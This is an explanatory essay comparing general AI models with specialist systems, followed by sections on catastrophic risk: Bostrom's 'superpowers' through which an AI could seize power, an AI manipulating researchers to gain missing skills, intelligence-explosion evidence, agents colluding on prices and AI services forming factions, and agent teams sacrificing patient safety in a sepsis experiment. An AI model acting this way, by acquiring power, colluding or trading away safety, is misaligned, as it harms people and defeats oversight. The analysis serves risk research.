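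A million copies of one model are the hardest case to judge, because copies can be alike without being united. When they serve separate users, each copy handles its own user's request and has no access to the other conversations. They may still give a million people the same bad advice on the same day. This could look like a coordinated campaign from outside, but identical weights would be enough to produce it without any communication. If one of these copies is a superintelligence, each of the others is a separate superintelligence. Whether they count as one system or many hardly matters for measuring ability, because an evaluator who has tested one copy has in effect tested them all.

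When the copies work together, they can pool what they learn and attempt projects far too large for one of them. They gain speed and capacity but hardly any breadth at first, since they all have the same knowledge and weaknesses. If one copy cannot judge whether a joke will offend, a million copies working together will not be able to either. Breadth can grow if the developer trains some copies further in different fields. Genewein and colleagues note that AI groups could train a specialist once and run as many copies of it as they need.

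The same machines may run a million copies of a model that serve separate users or a million that work on one project. An operator might need only to give the copies a common instruction and a way to exchange messages to switch from the first arrangement to the second. The number of systems could therefore fall from a million to one within hours without any change to the model, so a judgement about whether the copies form one system applies only to the arrangement that the evaluator examined.

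## Comparing general-purpose models with specialist systems

A network of AI systems gains little from its specialists if the general-purpose model at its centre does their work just as well. General-purpose models have overtaken slightly older specialists in programming and mathematics contests, and they have begun to compete in protein design. Specialists still lead in protein structure prediction, weather forecasting, chess and driving.

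Developers often make a specialist by giving a general model extra training in one field. A programming specialist that began as a chatbot may still be able to write a poem, whereas AlphaFold was built to predict protein structures and never had any other skills. This difference matters a great deal when judging whether a specialist is really narrow, but hardly at all when comparing scores.

### Programming contests

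The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly programming contest for school students. It has six problems worth 100 points each, and contestants may submit up to 50 solutions to each problem. El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describe o1-ioi, a system that OpenAI built for the 2024 contest. OpenAI started with its general model o1, gave it extra reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, and added a search procedure designed by hand:

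1. Split each problem into its separately scored subtasks and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask.
2. Have the model write 256 test inputs for each subtask, and group together the programs whose outputs match on all of them.
3. Rank the groups with a scoring function, and penalise programs that fail tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs, starting with the hardest subtask.

OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile of contestants. When OpenAI lifted the limit on submissions, the system scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. It had therefore written many better programs than the ones it submitted under the limit.

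The researchers later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without the elaborate procedure. They generated 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64. During training, it had developed its own way of checking its work by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the two programs' outputs.

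Ratings on CodeForces, a website for programming contests, show how much each step contributed.

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training in programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with its full search procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialisation added 541 points to o1, about three quarters of them from the search procedure. Moving from o1 to o3 added 1,051. The comparison shows how quickly a specialist can become obsolete when its developers have to keep up with new general models. It does not show that a general model beats an equally advanced specialist, because o3 was newer and had more training.

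*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes a specialist version of NVIDIA's general model Nemotron-3-Ultra, trained for contest programming. It scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant, and was the first AI system to outscore every human on an IOI problem set. It kept to the contest's time and submission limits but used up to 760 processors.

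The same researchers also tested models on the 2025 problems with a single attempt at each.

| Model | Share of points, IOI 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, the general model they started with | 45.5% |
| The specialist they made from it | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, the general model whose solutions it imitated | 66.0% |

The specialist improved a great deal but did not catch up with its general-purpose teacher. Its record depended heavily on search, which took five rounds of generating programs, submitting the most promising and revising them based on their scores. General models can use search too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score with gpt-oss-120b, a general model, achieved by generating many solutions and selecting among them.

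### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handles geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

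At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limits. Google had given its model some extra preparation in mathematics, so that model was somewhat specialised.

The difference of one solved problem is weak evidence of progress, because it is small and the two contests had different problems. The gains in speed and convenience are better evidence, because the general models needed neither translators nor extra days. AlphaProof still had the advantage that a computer could check its proofs, whereas human graders had to read the general models' proofs. By 2026 the leading systems had reached the top of the olympiad's scale, so its results can no longer show which approach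 is better.

AlphaProof also benefited from a general-purpose model. Google DeepMind had adapted Gemini to translate a large collection of math problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave AlphaProof far more practice material than people could have prepared by hand.

### Protein design

Biologists often want binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, for example to block it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design binders by reasoning and writing code. Its partner Onava made the proteins and tested them in a laboratory.

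In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of binders for five targets. Specialised models then chose amino acids that would fold into those shapes and selected which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19 per cent reported in the original 2023 paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

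This comparison favours the specialist, but it is rough. Hit rates depend on how strictly researchers screen the candidates beforehand, what they count as binding, and which targets they choose. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target, IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA. With a different set of five targets, the overall rate could easily have been half or twice as high.

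A second experiment relied less on specialised models, because the GPT-6 models chose the amino acids themselves. They redesigned parts of antibodies that already worked, which is easier than inventing a binder. In one set, 128 of 182 new versions bound to the target, and in another, 179 of 272 fragments could still bind.

OpenAI also ran comparisons by computer, without making the proteins.

| Task | Specialist | General-purpose model |
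|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a fixed structural feature | RFdiffusion, 27.8% | Internal OpenAI model, 43.7% |
| Design a protein with a specified overall fold | Proteina, 17.1% | Internal OpenAI model, 18.9% |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | DiffDock-L, 50% | GPT-6.2, 93% |

GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task, so only the stronger internal model was ahead. OpenAI warns that the models may have memorised answers to some of the tests. The general models also have an advantage that the scores don't measure. A biologist can tell them in plain words how many helices a protein should have or which amino acid to bury, whereas RFdiffusion does not take instructions in that form.

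Anthropic's models seem to have acquired some of their knowledge of biology in a different way. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave language models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein model Tu tested, including specialists. It failed on shuffled sequences but succeeded even on proteins first published after its training ended, so it had not simply memorised them. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on protein sequences in bulk. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of such training.

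If Tu is right, a general model can beat specialist systems partly because its developer trained it on the specialists' data. Such a model is still general, because one system can work in several fields. But its success in protein biology wouldn't show that it could do equally well in a field whose data it wasn't trained on.

### Where specialists still lead

OpenAI acknowledges that its models are worse than specialist systems at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a recent test in which general models beat the best automated methods from the early years of CASP, a long-running structure-prediction contest. AlphaFold is far better than those early methods. Ouyang tested Claude Mythos 5.1 while checking for signs of memorisation, and attributes such results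 to recalled data rather than to working out the fold as a human expert would.

The leading AI weather models are also specialists. They learn from decades of past weather and predict the next map of the atmosphere from the current one. In a 2024 comparison, Google DeepMind's GenCast beat the main European forecasting system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. Each of its maps gives more than 80 quantities at about a million points around the globe. A language model could run GenCast or explain a forecast to a farmer, but it would be far too slow at writing out the forecast itself. At 100 numbers a second, one map for twelve hours ahead would take more than nine days.

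In chess, the best engines have ratings roughly 700 points above those of the best humans. The usual formula for expected results is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

A chess player rated 700 points below an opponent should score fewer than two points in a hundred games. General language models have been much weaker at chess than the best humans. OpenAI's o3 won a tournament among such models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Newer models play better, but an engine examines millions of positions a second, while a model that reasons in words can examine only a few.

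Driving requires quick decisions as well as skill. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres while a language model reasons for five seconds. Robotaxis therefore use onboard computers to run software trained for driving. In 2024 Waymo, Google's sister company, experimented with a driving model built on Gemini, which took in camera images and wrote out the car's route as text. It planned routes well, but it could take in only a few images at a time, needed a lot of computation and did not use the laser sensors on Waymo's cars. Waymo has since used a version of Gemini as one component of its system to interpret unusual scenes.

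General models do best at work that people already do in words or code. Three of these four fields involve data that is not naturally text, such as sensor readings or maps of the atmosphere. In the fourth, chess, moves are easy to write down, but playing well takes an enormous amount of exact calculation.

### What favours each side

A general model benefits from money spent for other purposes. Suppose a hundred fields can each pay $10 million to develop an AI system. A specialist system gets $10 million, while a general model that serves all the fields gets $1 billion. If 5% of what the general model learns is useful in a given field, that field in effect gets $50 million of development, five times the specialist's budget. If only 0.5% is useful, the field gets $5 million, and the specialist should perform better. The result depends on how much the fields have in common. The experiment in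 which practice at mathematics improved coding suggests that these two subjects share a good deal with others, but predicting rainfall probably shares much less.

A specialist system's training data and capacity all go to one task, and its designers can build in a form of search that suits that task. It can also be much smaller than a general-purpose model. Ficek and colleagues trained a programming specialist that uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time. With one attempt per problem, it scored 48.5 per cent on IOI 2025, while the general-purpose Nemotron-3-Ultra, which uses 55 billion at a time, scored 45.5 per cent. The specialist needed roughly an eighteenth of the computation per word of output.

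Extra training in one field seems to achieve less when the general model is already strong. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research. heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that it scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, compared with 0.732 for the general GPT-5.4. On another test, LABBench2, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks, about what one would expect if the two models were equally good. It did better in June, when it beat the newer GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a third test, LifeSciBench, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, though that ranking left out Anthropic's models.

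Cost often decides which kind of system people use. Suppose a company could build a specialist for $2 million and run it for 1 cent per request, or adapt a general model for $50,000 and pay 10 cents per request. The specialist saves 9 cents per request, so it recovers its extra upfront cost of $1.95 million after about 22 million requests. A bank that checks card payments reaches that number quickly, but an insurer that handles 5,000 unusual claims a year would need more than 4,000 years. This helps explain why spam filters, recommendation systems and fraud detectors remain specialised, even though a general model could do a version of each job.

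### General models that use specialist tools

Many organisations combine general-purpose models with specialist systems. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*). Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, reports that 354 of 1,320 designs, or about 27 per cent, bound to their targets. The rate for GPT-6 designs was much lower, although the targets and screening differed.

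Claude designed the proteins with specialised programs, including RFdiffusion3 to generate shapes and ProteinMPNN to choose amino acids, and compared their results. Human protein designers use the same programs every day, as Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*. Anthropic gave Claude about 30,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of instructions on which tools to use, when to use them and which scores to trust. The project used 12,500 hours of processor time, which cost about $50,000 at the rate Anthropic paid, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000.

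Claude's results were good even by the standards of human experts with the same tools. In a second post, *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem* (2026), Wilke passes on an explanation from the biochemist Brandon Frenz. The main difference was ESMFold2, a new specialised model that predicts how proteins fold, which Claude used to score its designs. Few designers had adopted it yet, but Anthropic had told Claude to use it. On this account, much of the credit belongs to ESMFold2 and the people who chose it. Claude carried out a long and complicated procedure that would otherwise have required an expert.

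General-purpose models can also improve specialist systems. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes how an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 specialised biology models in under four weeks, making them about four times as fast on average.

Developers can connect general-purpose and specialist models even more closely. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* feeds the internal representations of ESM3, a specialised protein model, directly into the language model Qwen3. The combined system predicts what a protein does and gives reasons for its prediction, which ESM3 alone cannot do.

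A specialist's lead over a general model matters less when the general model can use the specialist as a tool. A general model that can run AlphaFold, for example, should predict protein structures about as well as AlphaFold does, provided it uses the program properly. The lead still matters to someone who controls access to the specialist or who can't afford to run both.

### The case for building specialists on purpose

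Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI developers should pursue specialisation instead of generality. In a section called "Why Specialization Wins", they argue that natural selection tends to favour designs that fit local conditions, because a generalist organism has traits suited to many environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them. They see a similar process in markets, where customers drop products that are too expensive or not accurate enough for the job. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, and their main example is AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on one scientific problem. They doubt that a system that also has to fold laundry will ever predict protein structures as well as a dedicated one.

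One objection comes from Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this but distinguish building human knowledge into a system from focusing the system on one subject. They argue that future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

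Those who argue that specialist systems will outperform general ones allow one exception. A general system could match a specialist if it became specialised internally, for instance by sending each request to a different part of its network. This is a large concession, because many leading models already work that way, and users still have a single system that can predict how proteins fold and plan a holiday. The argument also assumes equal resources, but general models have attracted far more money than most specialists. It holds up best in fields such as weather forecasting, where little of what a general model learns is useful.

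Other people favour specialist systems because they want the benefits of superhuman AI without building a system that can do everything. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to develop "humanist superintelligence". The aim was superhuman performance on particular problems, in fields such as medicine and clean energy, without unlimited autonomy.

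Microsoft's early evidence in medicine came from a diagnostic system that it tested on 304 difficult published cases. The system was a set of instructions that made o3, a general-purpose model, act as a panel of doctors with different roles, asking questions and ordering tests one at a time. At its most accurate setting, it reached the right diagnosis in 85.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 79 per cent for o3 alone and 20 per cent for a group of experienced doctors working without books, colleagues or AI. Most of the system's ability therefore came from the general-purpose model, and Microsoft had specialised only the way it was used.

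Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, made a related proposal in 2025. He argues that developers should not build systems that combine high levels of generality, intelligence and autonomy, but he would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of the three.

| System | Generality | Intelligence at its task | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | High | Low |
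| Robotaxi | Low | Fairly high | High |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | High | High | Low |
| General agent that works unsupervised for days | High | High | High |

Only the agent in the last row has the combination that Aguirre wants to avoid. But a chatbot can become such an agent without any change to the underlying model if a programmer connects it to other software and lets it keep working until it finishes the job. Low generality is harder to undo, because no instructions will enable AlphaFold to do legal work. A limit on generality is therefore probably the most robust of the three limits, but only if the system really is narrow.

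### Why companies keep building general systems

A company that needs AI for a new task can usually adapt a general model in days by writing instructions and supplying examples. A specialist system needs its own data, engineers and tests, and may be obsolete by the time it is ready, as almost happened with o1-ioi.

Buyers also have reasons to prefer general-purpose models. 凤凰网 points out that if GPT-6 could handle protein design, a drug company could replace its specialised tools with a single subscription. Using one system also means one contract, one security review and one way of working for staff to learn. A specialist system therefore has to be enough better or cheaper to justify adding it. A small advantage is enough in drug discovery, where one successful compound can be worth billions, but not in summarising meetings.

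Training from scratch is expensive, so developers increasingly build specialist systems from general models, as NVIDIA did for programming. The resulting specialist may keep many of the general model's abilities. Ficek and colleagues report only programming scores, so it is unclear whether their record-breaking system can still draft a contract or argue a political case. Training in one field sometimes damages other skills. For example, one model that learned mathematics by imitation got worse at following instructions. Such damage is accidental and uneven, so a developer who wanted to remove an ability would have to test whether it was gone.

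A plan to develop superhuman AI only in chosen fields therefore has to specify how the systems will be narrow. There are at least three ways to do it:

- Train a model only on data from the field, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold. This gives the most reliable limit, but it works only if the task needs little outside knowledge.
- Start with a general model and try to remove its other abilities. The developer then has to find out what is left.
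- Keep a general model and restrict what customers can ask it to do. The other abilities remain, and anyone who gets around the restriction can use them.

Medicine shows how hard the first approach can be. A program that detects tumours in scans can be narrow, but a system that replaces a good doctor has to understand a patient's account of her symptoms, notice that she is hiding how much she drinks, read research papers and explain the risks of an operation. A system that can do all this at a superhuman level has most of the abilities of a general model, and calling it a medical specialist mainly describes where it is used.

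### Could specialists replace a general system?

Specialist systems can be enough for well-defined tasks. A society that wanted only better weather forecasts, protein structure predictions and chess play would not need a general-purpose model. Specialist systems already provide all three, and the quality of their results can be measured.

Specialist systems can also support work that spans several fields if people coordinate them. Human experts were designing binders with specialised programs before Claude did, and Frenz's explanation suggests that they could match Claude's results once they adopted ESMFold2. These experts supplied the generality by deciding which proteins to design, choosing the tools, noticing when a result looked wrong and changing the plan. Narrow superhuman systems used this way could probably deliver much of the scientific benefit of a general one, though more slowly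 and only where enough experts were available.

Without people to coordinate specialist systems, another AI system would have to do it, and only general-purpose models coordinate well across many fields. Specialist systems are also poorly suited to new problems. When a new disease appears, there is no specialist system for it, and building one takes data that may not exist yet. A general model can start work from the first few case reports, even if it performs less well than a specialist eventually would.

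Nobody has measured how much would be lost by relying on people and specialist systems alone. The published contests don't measure this, because each system works alone on a single kind of problem, which leaves out the coordination that general models may do best. A direct test would give several teams of experts the same long research project and the same specialised tools, but let only half of the teams use a general model. If those teams did little or no better than the others, the case for building only specialist systems would be much stronger.

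## Which catastrophic risks depend on generality

Building only specialised AI systems would protect against some catastrophes but not others. People who favour this approach often do so for safety, because a system with one ability should be able to cause only one kind of harm. But a narrow program can help a chemist find new poisons, and simple trading software has already crashed a stock market for a few minutes. An AI system would need a much wider range of abilities to take control away from humanity permanently, though perhaps not as wide as the usual definition of superintelligence requires.

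### Narrow tools that people misuse

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, described an experiment they had run for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. Their machine-learning software normally proposes molecules that might treat a disease. They changed it to search for toxic molecules instead, and in under six hours it proposed about 40,000 that it predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

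The researchers did not make any of the molecules, so nobody knows how many are as poisonous as the software predicted. To turn one into a weapon, somebody would still have to make it, handle it safely and deliver it. But the software did not need abilities in other domains to produce the list.

Such a tool turns a scoring rule into a list of molecules and then stops. It has no information about the world outside chemistry, can't order supplies and has no plans that switching it off would interrupt. People provide the purpose and carry out every later step. The right precautions are therefore the ones for any dangerous equipment, such as limiting who can use it, and they don't require anyone to work out how to give an AI system good goals.

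Generality increases the risk of misuse by helping less skilled people. A molecule generator is mostly useful to people who already know chemistry. A general-purpose model might also explain the results, find mistakes and suggest what to do next, so more people could misuse it.

### Savants and Bostrom's six superpowers

The danger a savant system poses depends on which of its abilities are superhuman. Superhuman calendar arithmetic, for example, is harmless. In his 2014 book, Bostrom lists six abilities that could bring a system power, which he calls cognitive superpowers.

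| Superpower | What the system does extremely well | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improves AI systems, including itself | More ability of every kind |
| Strategizing | Plans towards distant goals and anticipates opponents | Success against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Predicts and persuades people | Human helpers and the support of organisations |
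| Hacking | Finds and exploits flaws in software | Computers, money and control of machinery |
| Technology research | Designs new technology | Weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Does work that people pay for | Money to buy services, equipment and influence |

Bostrom argues that a system with one superpower could use it to acquire the others. The most direct route starts from intelligence amplification, because a system that can improve itself can add the skills it lacks. A system that starts with only strategizing might take longer. It could devise a plan to make itself the focus of human researchers' efforts to build better AI, so that they would add the missing skills.

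The argument applies only to a system that takes actions towards a goal. AlphaFold is superhuman at one part of technology research, but it will never use that strength to gain money or influence, because it only predicts structures for the molecules it is given. Even an agent needs some breadth to identify which ability it lacks and find a way to get it. The agent's lead over others also has to last, since an attacker gains much less from superhuman hacking if defenders have an equally good program for finding software flaws and use it first.

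The people who control a specialised system may supply the abilities it lacks. For example, a government with a system that was superhuman only at hacking could do the planning and negotiating itself. The system would still be a tool, but it could give a small group of people enormous power over everyone else.

### The intelligence explosion

AI research is a special case because a system that is good at it could use that skill to gain the abilities it lacks. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this skill, since it begins when a machine can design better machines than people can. Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

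Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, but his argument for an intelligence explosion relies only on the machine's ability to design better machines. A system that was superhuman at AI research but hopeless at unrelated tasks such as diplomacy could also start one.

Whether the process would speed up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes twelve months, and every doubling makes research twice as fast.

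| Work needed for each new doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last one | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All further doublings fit within 24 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | All further doublings fit within 48 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

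The first two rows show hyperbolic growth, which in theory reaches infinity on a fixed date, though no physical process can do that. Genewein and colleagues note that natural limits usually bend such a curve into an S shape well before then, but nobody knows where the curve would bend for AI research.

They also distinguish three ways AI can improve AI. It can write better code and designs, which is closest to what Good had in mind. It can produce better training data, as game-playing programs do when they play against themselves. And groups of agents can specialise and use the resources they save to add more agents. AI companies already use weak versions of the first two, with people still involved.

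### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed study so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

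The estimate of twice the earlier pace is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the published findings as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That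 threshold is roughly a doubling of the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

#### TasteVal

METR's estimate does not show which research skills AI has. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured one of the most important, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. They separated this from programming by using two models:

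1. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words.
2. A second model, the Coder, writes the program, runs it on a single graphics processor and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8.
3. The Researcher uses the report to design the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed.

The test has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resistant to malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of processor time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

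Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and about every fourteen months before that.

A common objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion is that even a very fast thinker has to wait for experiments to finish. These results bear on that objection because a researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Doubling this skill has the same effect as running every experiment on a computer twice as fast.

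But other results in the study are less dramatic. The models' final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because scores usually rise slowly late in an attempt, so a small lead in score can correspond to many hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Real research rarely comes with a scoring rule. The test also gives the Researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving.

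None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the research literature, but no human expert's submission did either. The tasks evidently reward skilful use of known methods, so they cannot be used to tell whether AI is worse than people at inventing new ones.

#### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", revised its forecasts, mainly because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before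 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher could still be superhuman only at AI research, while an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would be close to a domain-general superintelligence. The forecast therefore gives a substantial chance that the first would lead to the second within about a year.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Much of the data comes from one company, so the agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Their main model had also just failed badly. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure. That is a reasonable way to update a forecast, but it cannot repair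 a model whose structure is wrong. However, the model had predicted too little progress, so its failure is not a reason to expect the superhuman researcher later.

### What could slow an intelligence explosion

Faster research does not speed up everything that AI depends on. Genewein and colleagues combine three trends into "effective compute", a measure of how much AI developers can do with their computers. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms let the same hardware do about 3 times as much. The product is roughly 11-fold growth in effective compute a year.

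If AI made algorithms improve twice as fast, the last factor would rise from 3 to 9 and the total from about 11 to about 34. This is a large change, but overall growth would be only about 45 per cent faster, because factories and power stations would still expand at the old rate. AI could also help design better chips, but factories would still have to make them.

Experiments may also need more computation as models grow. If a useful test of a new idea requires training a model ten times as large, better judgement about which tests to run may only offset the extra computation. Genewein and colleagues add that the money, energy and data needed for each further improvement could rise very quickly, as in the bottom row of the table of doublings.

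The objection to rapid self-improvement most relevant to generality is that a system needs a reliable way to tell whether each new version is better than the last. A computer can check an answer in mathematics or programming in seconds, but it can't do the same for a ten-year business strategy or a peace negotiation. Rapid self-improvement might therefore make a system extremely capable in fields where answers are easy to check, with much slower progress elsewhere.

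These objections concern how long AI could accelerate AI research and whether the acceleration would spread to every domain. None of them shows that AI cannot accelerate the research. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Networks with nobody in charge

A group of systems can cause harm that none of them could cause alone. Bostrom's book describes how American shares lost about a trillion dollars of value within minutes on 6 May 2010 and then regained most of it. A program had begun to sell a very large number of contracts, which high-speed trading programs bought and rapidly resold to each other while prices collapsed. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped end the fall. These programs had no general ability, no common goal and no plan to damage the market.

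Schneider fears something similar with far more capable AI systems. The classic control problem concerns one superintelligent system that outthinks the people who built it. She and Kyle Kilian describe a "megasystem control problem", in which many AI services interact in ways that nobody designed. The services come from organisations that may be competing, and some users try to subvert them. Testing one service alone cannot reveal how thousands of them will interact, and no company or government has authority over the whole system.

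Companies release new chatbots cautiously and correct them when they misbehave, as Microsoft did with Sydney. Schneider thinks this helps with a single system but compares it to watching one bird to explain how a flock moves. In the worst cases she describes, AI services form alliances and warring factions, break into critical systems or spread information that destabilises a society.

The 2010 crash supports her claim that interactions between even simple programs can surprise everyone. The claim that separate services would join together and pursue something harmful has much less support. Her main example is OpenAI's game of hide-and-seek, but those agents had repeatedly trained together to win it. Commercial services also have owners who can disconnect them, at least while the owners understand what is going wrong.

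#### Collusion and accountability

Tomašev and colleagues discuss specific dangers in networks of agents, including networks that might grow into a patchwork AGI without anyone recognising it. One danger is collusion, which can require very little intelligence. For example, the pricing agents of several shops could learn that none of them gains by starting a price war, and keep prices high without exchanging messages.

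The "problem of many hands" arises when so many participants contribute to a result that nobody is clearly responsible. A hospital might run out of a drug because one agent delayed an order, another sold the reserve stock and a third did not forward a warning. If each of them followed its instructions, an investigator may find no single decision to blame and no owner who has to pay damages.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety measures inside each agent, monitoring, and regulation. If each layer missed one harmful event in ten and the failures were independent, only one event in 10,000 would get past all four. If all four layers missed the same events, one in ten would get through.

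They also want agent markets isolated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with people checking results before they take effect. This would prevent many accidents, but companies want agents because they can act in the real world quickly and without constant checking, so there would be strong pressure to weaken the isolation.

### Two experiments with groups of agents

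Recent experiments show how groups of agents can fail without any hostile goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that behave well alone also behave well as a team. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. The programmers worked on separate parts of the project and, in the basic setup, could not message each other.

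One project was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the lowest possible average was $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose whether to miss the target for catching sepsis or exceed the cost limit.

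Teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. For two less capable models, the gaps were about one point and five points. On a second project, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others lost 12 to 17. A more capable model therefore does not reliably make a team safer or less safe.

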